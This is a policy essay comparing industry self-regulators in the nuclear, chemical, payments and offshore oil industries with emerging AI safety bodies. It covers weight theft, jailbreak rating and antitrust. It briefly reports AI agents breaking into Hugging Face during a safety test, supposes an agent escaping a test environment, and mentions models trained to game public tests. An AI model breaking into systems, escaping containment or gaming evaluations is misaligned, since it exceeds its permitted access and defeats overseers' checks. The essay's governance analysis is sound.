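In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox, who taught at New York University's business school, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

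The US government requires plants above a certain size to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release. A plant that released more than that counted as dirtier than expected. They then averaged the scores of each company's plants and compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

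In 1990 members of Responsible Care were dirtier than other companies of similar size in the same lines of business. Over the next six years they also improved more slowly than non-members. A second comparison, which measured each company against its own record, found no significant difference, but it relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

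The industry as a whole cut its toxic releases by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing campaigners' attention to non-members. Members may also have looked worse than they were if they counted their releases more carefully than non-members did.

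King and Lenox blame free-riding. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining, because it most needs a respectable label (adverse selection). Once it has the label, it can save the money it would otherwise have spent on cleaning up (moral hazard). The label also makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

The evidence is better for moral hazard than for adverse selection. Most of the 1990 members had presumably joined the trade association before Responsible Care existed, so they cannot have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined later were no dirtier than existing members, and clean companies did not leave.

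### Did outside audits help?

By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

Third-party certification should have made free-riding harder, but two later studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants before and after Responsible Care introduced certification, using plants outside the program as a control. On average, certification had no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined accidents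 at 1,136 facilities over the same years, 1996 to 2010, and also found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are uncommon, so the accident study could have missed a small improvement.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors examined how a company managed its environmental work rather than how much it polluted. A company can have an excellent procedure for setting targets and still set targets that are easy to meet.

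Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents before the audits began. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Comparing members with similar non-members gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

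The larger estimate relies on the fact that companies were more likely to join if regulators were pressing them about pollution. It assumes that this pressure did not also affect accidents, which is doubtful because a manager worried about inspectors may tighten controls on everything. But even by the smaller estimate, the programme would save $180 million a year. The programme plausibly worked better on accidents than on pollution, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies have the same kind of self-interest in following INPO's advice on avoiding shutdowns.

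### The chemical industry tries security

After the September 2001 attacks, ACC added a security code to Responsible Care. Members had to look for weaknesses at their plants, fix them and have a third party confirm that they had done so. By 2006 they had spent nearly $3 billion on security, according to Bulk Transporter's *Chertoff, ACC representatives urge legislation to protect chemical facilities*.

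The code covered only a small share of the dangerous sites. In 2004 GAO reported that ACC's members ran about 1,000, or 7%, of the facilities that had to prepare for a major chemical release. Other trade associations had security programmes too, but some offered only guidance. GAO also noted that nobody outside the industry ensured that companies had assessed their weaknesses properly. A third party could confirm that a company had built a planned fence without checking whether the fence was adequate.

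The government lost patience. In 2006 Michael Chertoff, then secretary of homeland security, said that some plants were counting on the industry's generally good record to "hide among the leaves and essentially freeload" (quoted in CBS News' *Government Warns Chemical Plants*). ACC agreed that the government should set and enforce standards at every chemical plant. Its members had already paid for better security, so they had little to lose from a law that made their competitors pay too.

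Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) later that year, and the programme began in 2007. Any site with at least a set amount of any of some 300 listed chemicals had to report it. By 2023 the government had classed about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 sites with hazardous chemicals as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, on subjects from fences to cybersecurity, but could choose how to meet them. Inspectors from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to visit every two years and could order a site to correct its faults.

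CISA was making about 160 inspections a month when the programme ended, and more than a third revealed gaps in security, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). Murray ran the programme and wanted Congress to renew it. But the sites had known for years that inspectors would come, so it would be unsafe to assume that they would have found the gaps themselves.

Companies seem to have liked the inspections. In *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals*, Kinnard and Santana report that an executive at Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, said the inspectors preferred to "find it and fix it" rather than issue fines. Companies also told GAO that they could discuss their weaknesses candidly with their contacts at CISA without fear of punishment. Government inspectors, and not only an industry's own body, can evidently win that kind of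 trust.

### What happened when the duty ended?

CFATS needed periodic renewal. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

Paul argued that regulation favours big companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. He also guessed that companies would keep their fences and barbed wire without regulation, to protect their investment. He was probably right about the fences, but an attack could destroy more than a company's investment. The government estimates that over 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site with high-risk chemicals, and a company has less reason to pay for their protection than for its own.

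When the American Chemistry Council surveyed 79 companies in January 2024, 96% supported renewing the lapsed Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), according to its *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024). Over half opposed leaving regulation to individual states, whose rules might conflict, so some of the support for CFATS may have been a preference for one regulator over many.

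It is not clear what companies did once they no longer had to comply. Brenntag said it would keep to its existing plans, but worried that companies under financial pressure might not. Respondents to ACC's survey expected to consider changing their security measures and spending over time. The published results do not show how many made changes, or whether they cut anything. ACC's members are also the companies most likely to maintain good security, because they had a code before the law required one.

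The government does not know how the end of CFATS has affected security either. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the program has been discontinued and that owners now decide for themselves what security they need. CISA had not assessed the effects. It can no longer require sites to say what chemicals they hold, and its old inspection data are not in a form that GAO could readily review. The government has therefore lost most of its means of using this rare chance to learn whether companies maintain their security when they are not required to.

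CISA has a voluntary programme, ChemLock, which offers free advice and site assessments. Murray warned in 2023 that it was "in no way a replacement" for CFATS. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security has since fallen, from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency has stopped most of ChemLock's site visits.

Companies have been unable to replace the CFATS checks of workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists, because they cannot see the list. The government had vetted about 500,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals and found 13 who were on it. The checks cost around $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, but the checks were cheap compared with the damage that one insider could do.

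Everyone GAO interviewed in the industry said losing vetting was their biggest security problem. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting on a voluntary basis. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security refused, citing privacy, legal difficulties and cost.

### Why shops obey the card networks

A shop that wants to accept Visa or Mastercard needs a contract with a bank that processes its payments. The contract requires the shop to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, common rules on matters such as encrypting card numbers and limiting which employees can see them. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded a council in 2006 to maintain the standard.

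The card networks enforce the rules that the council writes. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while small shops usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop that broke the rules, the network can charge the shop's bank, which will normally pass the charge on to the shop. A shop that still does not comply may be barred from taking cards, which few shops could survive.

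Unlike INPO's members, shops do not inspect one another, and most would not care if a competitor suffered a theft. They comply because the card networks control something they need, and the networks care because fraud costs banks money and makes customers trust cards less. Decker and Rauhut drew a similar lesson from other industries, where a big buyer can require its suppliers to meet a standard.

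The arrangement has two main weaknesses. First, an assessment shows only that a shop met the rules when someone checked. The American retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Second, retailers complain, with reason, that the networks write the rules and set the penalties while shops pay for most of the work. A network that bears little of a rule's cost may demand too much, or may make shops protect an insecure card when redesigning the card would be better.

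### Offshore oil and Ellis's doubts

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in US history. President Obama appointed a commission, which heard from INPO that August. According to Claims Journal, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new industry body would supplement strong federal regulation.

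The commission's final report recommended an industry-run organisation modelled on INPO. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, announced its own safety programme for deepwater drilling. It promised to borrow from the nuclear and chemical industries and to use independent auditors, according to NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model*, a post on the nuclear trade association's blog.

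The result was the Center for Offshore Safety, which opened in 2011. It sets requirements for the outside firms that audit companies' safety management systems, collects data on accidents and near misses, and shares lessons among its members. The biggest departure from the commission's advice is that the center is part of API. The commission had wanted the new body to operate separately, because API also lobbies for the industry. API would find it harder to argue against new regulation if its own safety staff found that drilling is dangerous.

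The center also relies on audits of management systems, as Responsible Care did after 2005. INPO, by contrast, watches plants at work and grades them. Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, said that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately". An oil company's chief executive would probably not respond as urgently to an auditor's report on a management system.

INPO's former head, Ellis, doubted that other industries could copy it, because one accident had transformed the whole nuclear industry and because utilities competed little, used similar technology and had no secrets to protect. Offshore oil has also had a major accident, but it lacks the other advantages. Oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard what they know about the rock beneath the sea. A single well may involve an oil company, the rig's owner and several contractors, so it is less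 clear which chief executive should answer for a mistake.

These are good reasons to expect an INPO for oil to be harder to build, but they don't justify putting it inside API. Ellis himself credits INPO's success partly to its independence and its focus on nuclear safety "and nothing else", and oil companies could have copied both. Competition also need not stop them from sharing safety lessons. Morris thought a strong industry body would have circulated warnings about well pressure long before the blowout, and a company can describe such a problem without revealing where it thinks the oil is.

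### What makes companies comply?

A disaster isn't enough to produce a strong industry body. The nuclear, chemical and oil industries each had a disaster, but only nuclear companies gave outsiders real power over them. The card networks built a powerful system without a comparable disaster.

| Body | Who has to take part | What a company can lose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | In practice, every US nuclear utility | Cheaper insurance, other chief executives' respect and, if the regulator steps in, permission to operate | INPO's staff and experts from other utilities |
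| Responsible Care | Members of the trade association | Membership, though nobody had lost it for breaking the codes by 2000 | The company itself, then outside auditors from 2005 |
| Card security standard | Every shop that takes cards | Money and the ability to take cards | Assessors for the largest merchants; small shops usually check themselves |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Companies that choose to join | Little that the center itself controls | Outside auditors |

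The most important difference between these bodies is what a company can lose by ignoring them. King and Lenox thought that INPO succeeded because the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", able to punish a utility that ignored its peers. INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and on one of those occasions the NRC ordered a shutdown. The card networks don't need a regulator to punish a shop, because they can stop it from taking cards themselves.

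The share of sites a body covers matters almost as much. ACC members' plants made up only 7% of hazardous sites, so even if they had all been perfectly protected, a terrorist could have attacked one of the others. A body can avoid this problem if companies cannot do business without it, but a trade association usually can't make its critics join.

Independent checks alone are less useful than their popularity suggests. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists impartial evaluation as a feature of effective programmes, along with outside pressure and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care added impartial evaluation in 2005, but emissions did not measurably change. An auditor helps most when the standard describes a result, such as less pollution or guards staying awake, and when someone with power over the company will act on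 a failure.

Four bodies are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in many other ways. Ellis's conditions still help explain why INPO could rely so heavily on peer pressure. But shops follow a common security standard even though they compete fiercely, use all kinds of equipment and have plenty of secrets. Ellis's conditions therefore seem to matter most when companies have to discipline one another as equals, and much less when they all depend on the same insurer, customer or regulator.

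## What have AI companies set up, and what would a stronger body need?

The leading American AI companies share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them plan a new body to set safety standards. The Forum has six members and less money than WINS, and its tasks do not include inspecting or grading anyone. Outsiders already assess companies' safety policies but rely largely on what the companies publish. A stronger body would need regular access to companies, and a regulator, insurer or customer willing to act on its findings.

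### What an AI company has to protect

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and remove its safeguards. A stock check can reveal that uranium is missing, but copying weights leaves the originals in place. Even if the police find a stolen copy, nobody can be sure it was the only one.

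A company can at least slow down a thief who is copying a model's weights by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection that carries one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

Research secrets, such as a better way to train a model, are harder to guard because an employee can remember them. The third danger is that a customer, without stealing anything, may find a way around the safeguards developers build into a model to stop it from helping with, say, a cyberattack. A reproducible technique for doing this is called a jailbreak.

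### A forum with six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and these six companies were still the only members when the Forum's executive director testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). The Forum identifies good practice, supports research and helps members share information. It concentrates on severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

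The Frontier Model Forum's income was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). INPO spent nearly 40 times as much in 2024. The Forum's report gives no staff count, but if an employee costs $250,000 a year, $3 million would pay for 12 people and nothing else. The Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world, so they could easily afford to contribute more.

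INPO's board consists of utility executives, whereas at least four of the Forum's six directors work on policy or public affairs for their companies. These directors are well placed to agree on a publication, but they probably can't order engineers to change how model weights are stored.

To join the Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety and clearly intend to contribute. Requiring a good record protects the Forum's reputation, but it also excludes careless companies, which a security body most needs to reach if thieves look for the weakest site.

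The Forum's early publications on security were modest. A July 2024 brief described how companies were protecting their models, and another that November suggested how defenders could use AI against cyberattacks. Since June 2025, the Forum has also managed the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme. One of the fund's grants helped pay for a 322-question test on troubleshooting virus experiments, which developers can use to check whether a model can answer such questions well enough to be dangerous.

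A newer project is more like INPO's work. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set out a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover, then combine the scores into a rating. A jailbreak that takes an expert a week and produces textbook material would rate low, while a sentence any customer could paste in to get a working attack would rate high.

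This should help companies fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It is inviting comments until 21 December 2026.

### What the members tell one another

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information voluntarily, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. It covers:

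- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt the data that a model learns from
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a company's systems and how
- worrying capabilities, such as signs that a model could help make a biological weapon or act on its own.

By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could be innocent or dangerous, such as a question about a virus that a vaccine researcher or a terrorist might ask. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum.

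The exchanges are confidential, and the Forum's lawyers designed them to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The Forum says the exchanges have helped members improve security, but it has given no figures for how often members share or how many weaknesses they have fixed as a result. The full agreement is not public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it, as a commenter on an online forum noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

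Companies seem to share information most readily when withholding it would cost them money. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to exchange ways of detecting distillation by Chinese competitors, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article that cites Bloomberg. Distillation here means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. All three lose if a competitor can cheaply imitate their models, much as nuclear operators all lose if a cyberattack can stop their reactors.

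### The government's information-sharing centre

Many industries in the United States have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies warn one another about cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan assigned the job of setting up an AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In February 2026 an official said talks with industry were continuing, but he did not know when the AI-ISAC would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

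That July the White House announced a group with the more immediate task of sharing the software vulnerabilities that advanced models had found and coordinating repairs. Its members would be AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals and banks. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the group included developers of open models, though the government did not name them. The group should help protect everyone outside the AI companies from attackers who use AI, but it would not by itself tell an AI company whether its own weights were safe.

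Companies may hesitate to speak frankly to the government. The Department of Homeland Security recently revived a council for discussing threats to essential services, but without its predecessor's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In a brief on sharing information and reporting incidents, Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer legal protections. INPO had similar worries, so it fought for years to keep the reports it gave the NRC from becoming public.

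### Lessons from two successful industries

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, January 2025) compares AI with aviation and nuclear power. It draws four lessons from each industry and uses them to make five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators. Its main conclusion is that voluntary programmes can play an important part in governing AI, because they can use companies' expertise and money that governments lack to reduce new risks without burdening companies excessively.

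The Forum's members see attacks on their own models every day, so they are the obvious people to write a scale for jailbreaks. INPO has likewise relied on thousands of experts from utilities.

But Simpson and colleagues chose aviation and nuclear power, where they say industry bodies had been key to improving safety. Comparing successes can show how such bodies work, but not how often they fail. The chemical industry, which they left out, had a programme whose members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Aviation and nuclear power also have strong regulators, so the success of their voluntary programmes is weak evidence of what AI companies could do without a strong regulator.

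A light burden on members isn't clearly an advantage. INPO's visits are intrusive, its dues are high, and a bad grade is expensive. Utilities would probably have changed less if INPO had demanded less of them.

### Would one company's disaster hurt the others?

If one AI company's stolen or uncontrolled model caused a catastrophe, governments would very probably restrict every company's advanced models. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the break-in drew attention to the risks of agents in general and made common standards seem more urgent.

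An AI company may, however, gain from a smaller incident at a rival, as long as the harm is not bad enough to frighten governments. Customers who lose confidence in one model can switch to a competitor's within hours. Most US utilities served their own regions, so a shutdown at one brought few customers to another.

Companies also disagree about how great the danger is. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accepted that AI needs guardrails but accused the biggest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nuclear companies had less reason to disagree about the danger because they had seen an accident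 destroy a reactor and its owner's finances.

### Who could look inside?

AI companies have far more to hide from one another than utilities do. Engineers from a rival who spent two weeks in an AI company's offices might learn how it trains its models and use that knowledge to catch up.

A security review could avoid most of these secrets. Reviewers do not need to know how a company trains its models in order to ask how many people can copy the weights, whether copying them sets off an alarm and how quickly anyone responds. AI companies also already place some trust in competitors. Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon and Google, which also develop models, and relies on contracts and technical safeguards to protect its own.

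The reviewers need not come from competitors either, because banks, cloud companies and government agencies also employ people who know how to guard valuable data. A body with its own permanent staff could hire some of them and bar them from working for an AI company for, say, two years afterwards. It would lose one of INPO's advantages, that visiting experts take good ideas back to their employers, but it could circulate those ideas itself.

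### Would companies accept grades?

Outsiders already assess AI companies without being invited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, their plans for managing severe risks. Some frameworks still lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or clear statements of who decides, though Anthropic's included commitments to third-party audits. Companies may dismiss the institute's criticism because it campaigns for stricter control of AI, but they can't easily dispute what is missing from their own documents.

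Anyone can also test a model that a company sells. But a test of its behaviour can't show how well the company guards the model's weights, and a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

INPO keeps its grades private, so a chief executive can let inspectors see the worst parts of a plant. AI companies would find a private grade easier to accept than a public one. The Forum could start by telling each member's chief executive how many high-rated jailbreaks people had found in the company's models that year and how long the company took to fix them, alongside the other five members' anonymous results. The time taken would be the fairer measure, because more people try to break popular models, which would raise the number found.

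### Who would act on a bad grade?

Nuclear utilities take INPO's grades seriously partly because the NRC and NEIL, the insurer that utilities own together, do. AI companies do not appear to have an equivalent insurer. Six large companies could create one, but they are rich enough to bear most losses themselves, and no insurer could cover the worst disasters in full. Big customers such as banks might have more influence than an insurer if they refused to buy from a company that had failed a security review, much as card networks refuse to deal with shops that fail theirs.

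The US government can already block the release of an AI model. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases based on criteria it had not specified. By then, three states had passed laws on AI companies' safety frameworks. A government that can block releases could give an industry body great influence over companies by relying on its findings, as the NRC relies on INPO to check training. But companies can't prepare for criteria they don't know, and officials could ignore the body whenever they liked.

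In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a more formal arrangement, a US-led body funded mostly by industry that would test the most powerful models before release. It could also slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. US law requires most of those firms to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it.

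The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026) that the three companies are planning a standards body without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said how SAFA would enforce its standards.

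FINRA is powerful because a broker it expels can lose its business. Without a law, SAFA would lack that power, and an AI company it expelled could go on selling its models unless governments or customers decided otherwise.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

All the Forum's members are American. Developers elsewhere have sometimes made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

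Members could not sensibly tell Chinese companies how they detect distillation, since some of those companies are suspected of doing it. Warnings about safety failures are safer to share. If an agent escapes from a test environment, a developer in Beijing needs the warning as much as one in San Francisco, and gains little commercial advantage from it. WANO has kept reactor operators from countries hostile to each other in the same organisation by concentrating on safety. But former Russian partners returned to Chornobyl with an occupying army, so an AI body would have to keep safety lessons well apart from details of anyone's defences.

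Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they have no reason to guard them beforehand. But they can't withdraw a model after release if someone finds a dangerous use for it, so their most important check is the test before release. According to Li, SAFA's first round of assessments is not expected to cover Meta or many open-model developers, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out would make SAFA easier to start, but a criminal could then use a model that SAFA had never assessed.

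### Can competitors agree to be careful?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers worse off. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in California and asked to represent subscribers across the country.

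The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to give customers less progress than competition would have produced (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement, not just a shared opinion.

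Amodei had foreseen this problem and wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting on common safety requirements. Both could be right, because the risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Agreement | Example | Antitrust risk |
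|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | One company tells the others about a new jailbreak | Low, because customers lose nothing |
| Set a security standard | Members agree on how to guard weights | Usually low, but higher if the standard shuts out small competitors |
| Slow down together | No member trains a larger model before an agreed date | High, because customers get less than competition would give them |

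INPO has pressed individual utilities to close an unsafe plant, but it does not ask the whole industry to produce less electricity. An AI body that only inspected security would therefore face much less antitrust risk than one that set the pace of development.

Politicians have been more hostile to an antitrust exemption than to the underlying safety work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and an exemption at once. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration used that term, meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, for the companies' bid. The bid described in that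 article was for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the waiver in Amodei's essay.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also reportedly tried to attach an exemption to a defense bill that Congress was considering (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

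Companies may need less than this. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* to consider whether current law already covers such cooperation or whether regulators should issue clearer guidance.

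Guidance from the Justice Department would be enough for sharing jailbreaks or setting a security standard. The department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but its opinion does not bind courts or stop private citizens, such as subscribers, from suing. If companies want to slow down together, they would be safer if the government ordered all of them to do so. A legal requirement would also cover competitors that had refused to join.

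### Which of INPO's jobs do others already do?

Other organisations already perform parts of INPO's role for AI, but none of them has INPO's regular access to companies.

| INPO's function | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Examine a company from inside | Third-party audits, to which Anthropic has committed itself | Some companies' frameworks lack truly independent audits |
| Grade performance | The index from the Future of Life Institute | The institute has no right to inspect how companies guard their weights |
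| Circulate lessons | The Frontier Model Forum | Sharing is voluntary and mostly limited to six companies |
| Check staff training | None obvious | No regulator relies on an industry body for it |
| Press a chief executive to act | Journalists, former employees and governments | Other chief executives have no regular occasion to do so |

CAISI also tests models, though some people planning SAFA think it lacks the resources to do everything the newest models require. An industry body would add little by creating another index of companies' published policies. It could do more by checking how well companies protect their model weights and research secrets, because outsiders can't test that over the internet without breaking in. Outsiders therefore can't currently tell which company is easiest to steal from.

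### Would an industry body delay regulation?

The case for an industry body is strongest while Congress and the White House do little. Companies can write a standard in months and revise it when a new kind of attack appears. They can pay salaries that attract the best engineers, which Hassabis thought essential. An industry can also ask more of its members than the law does. INPO, for example, judges how well managers run a plant even when the plant has broken no rules.

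Critics fear that politicians will treat a voluntary body as a reason to do nothing. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute that draws on financial crises, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can do a limited job but can't replace public oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Several organisations already exist. Besides the Forum and SAFA, there is Appia, which OpenAI supports and which works on making safety practices compatible across companies and countries, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

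SAFA did not cause the delay in Washington. The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, and turned to their own only after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to Li, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards before the government became more involved. SAFA could therefore be a first step towards regulation, but it also gives the White House an excuse to wait for as long as the companies disagree.

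The chemical industry's experience suggests that the danger is real but avoidable. Its trade association had a security code for about five years before Congress acted, but by then the association supported a law. SAFA's founders could make the same outcome more likely by writing standards that a regulator could adopt. They could also give CAISI every test result and incident report from the start. If they refused, people could reasonably suspect that they wanted SAFA instead of a regulator.

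The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* stressed in July 2026 that the success of a body modeled on FINRA would depend on its design. For security, the most important choice is whether membership gives inspectors the right to enter members' sites. A body that had to ask permission each time would mostly visit companies with little to hide, as WINS does. A company that had promised access in advance could still refuse, but its competitors, customers and the government would know it had refused.
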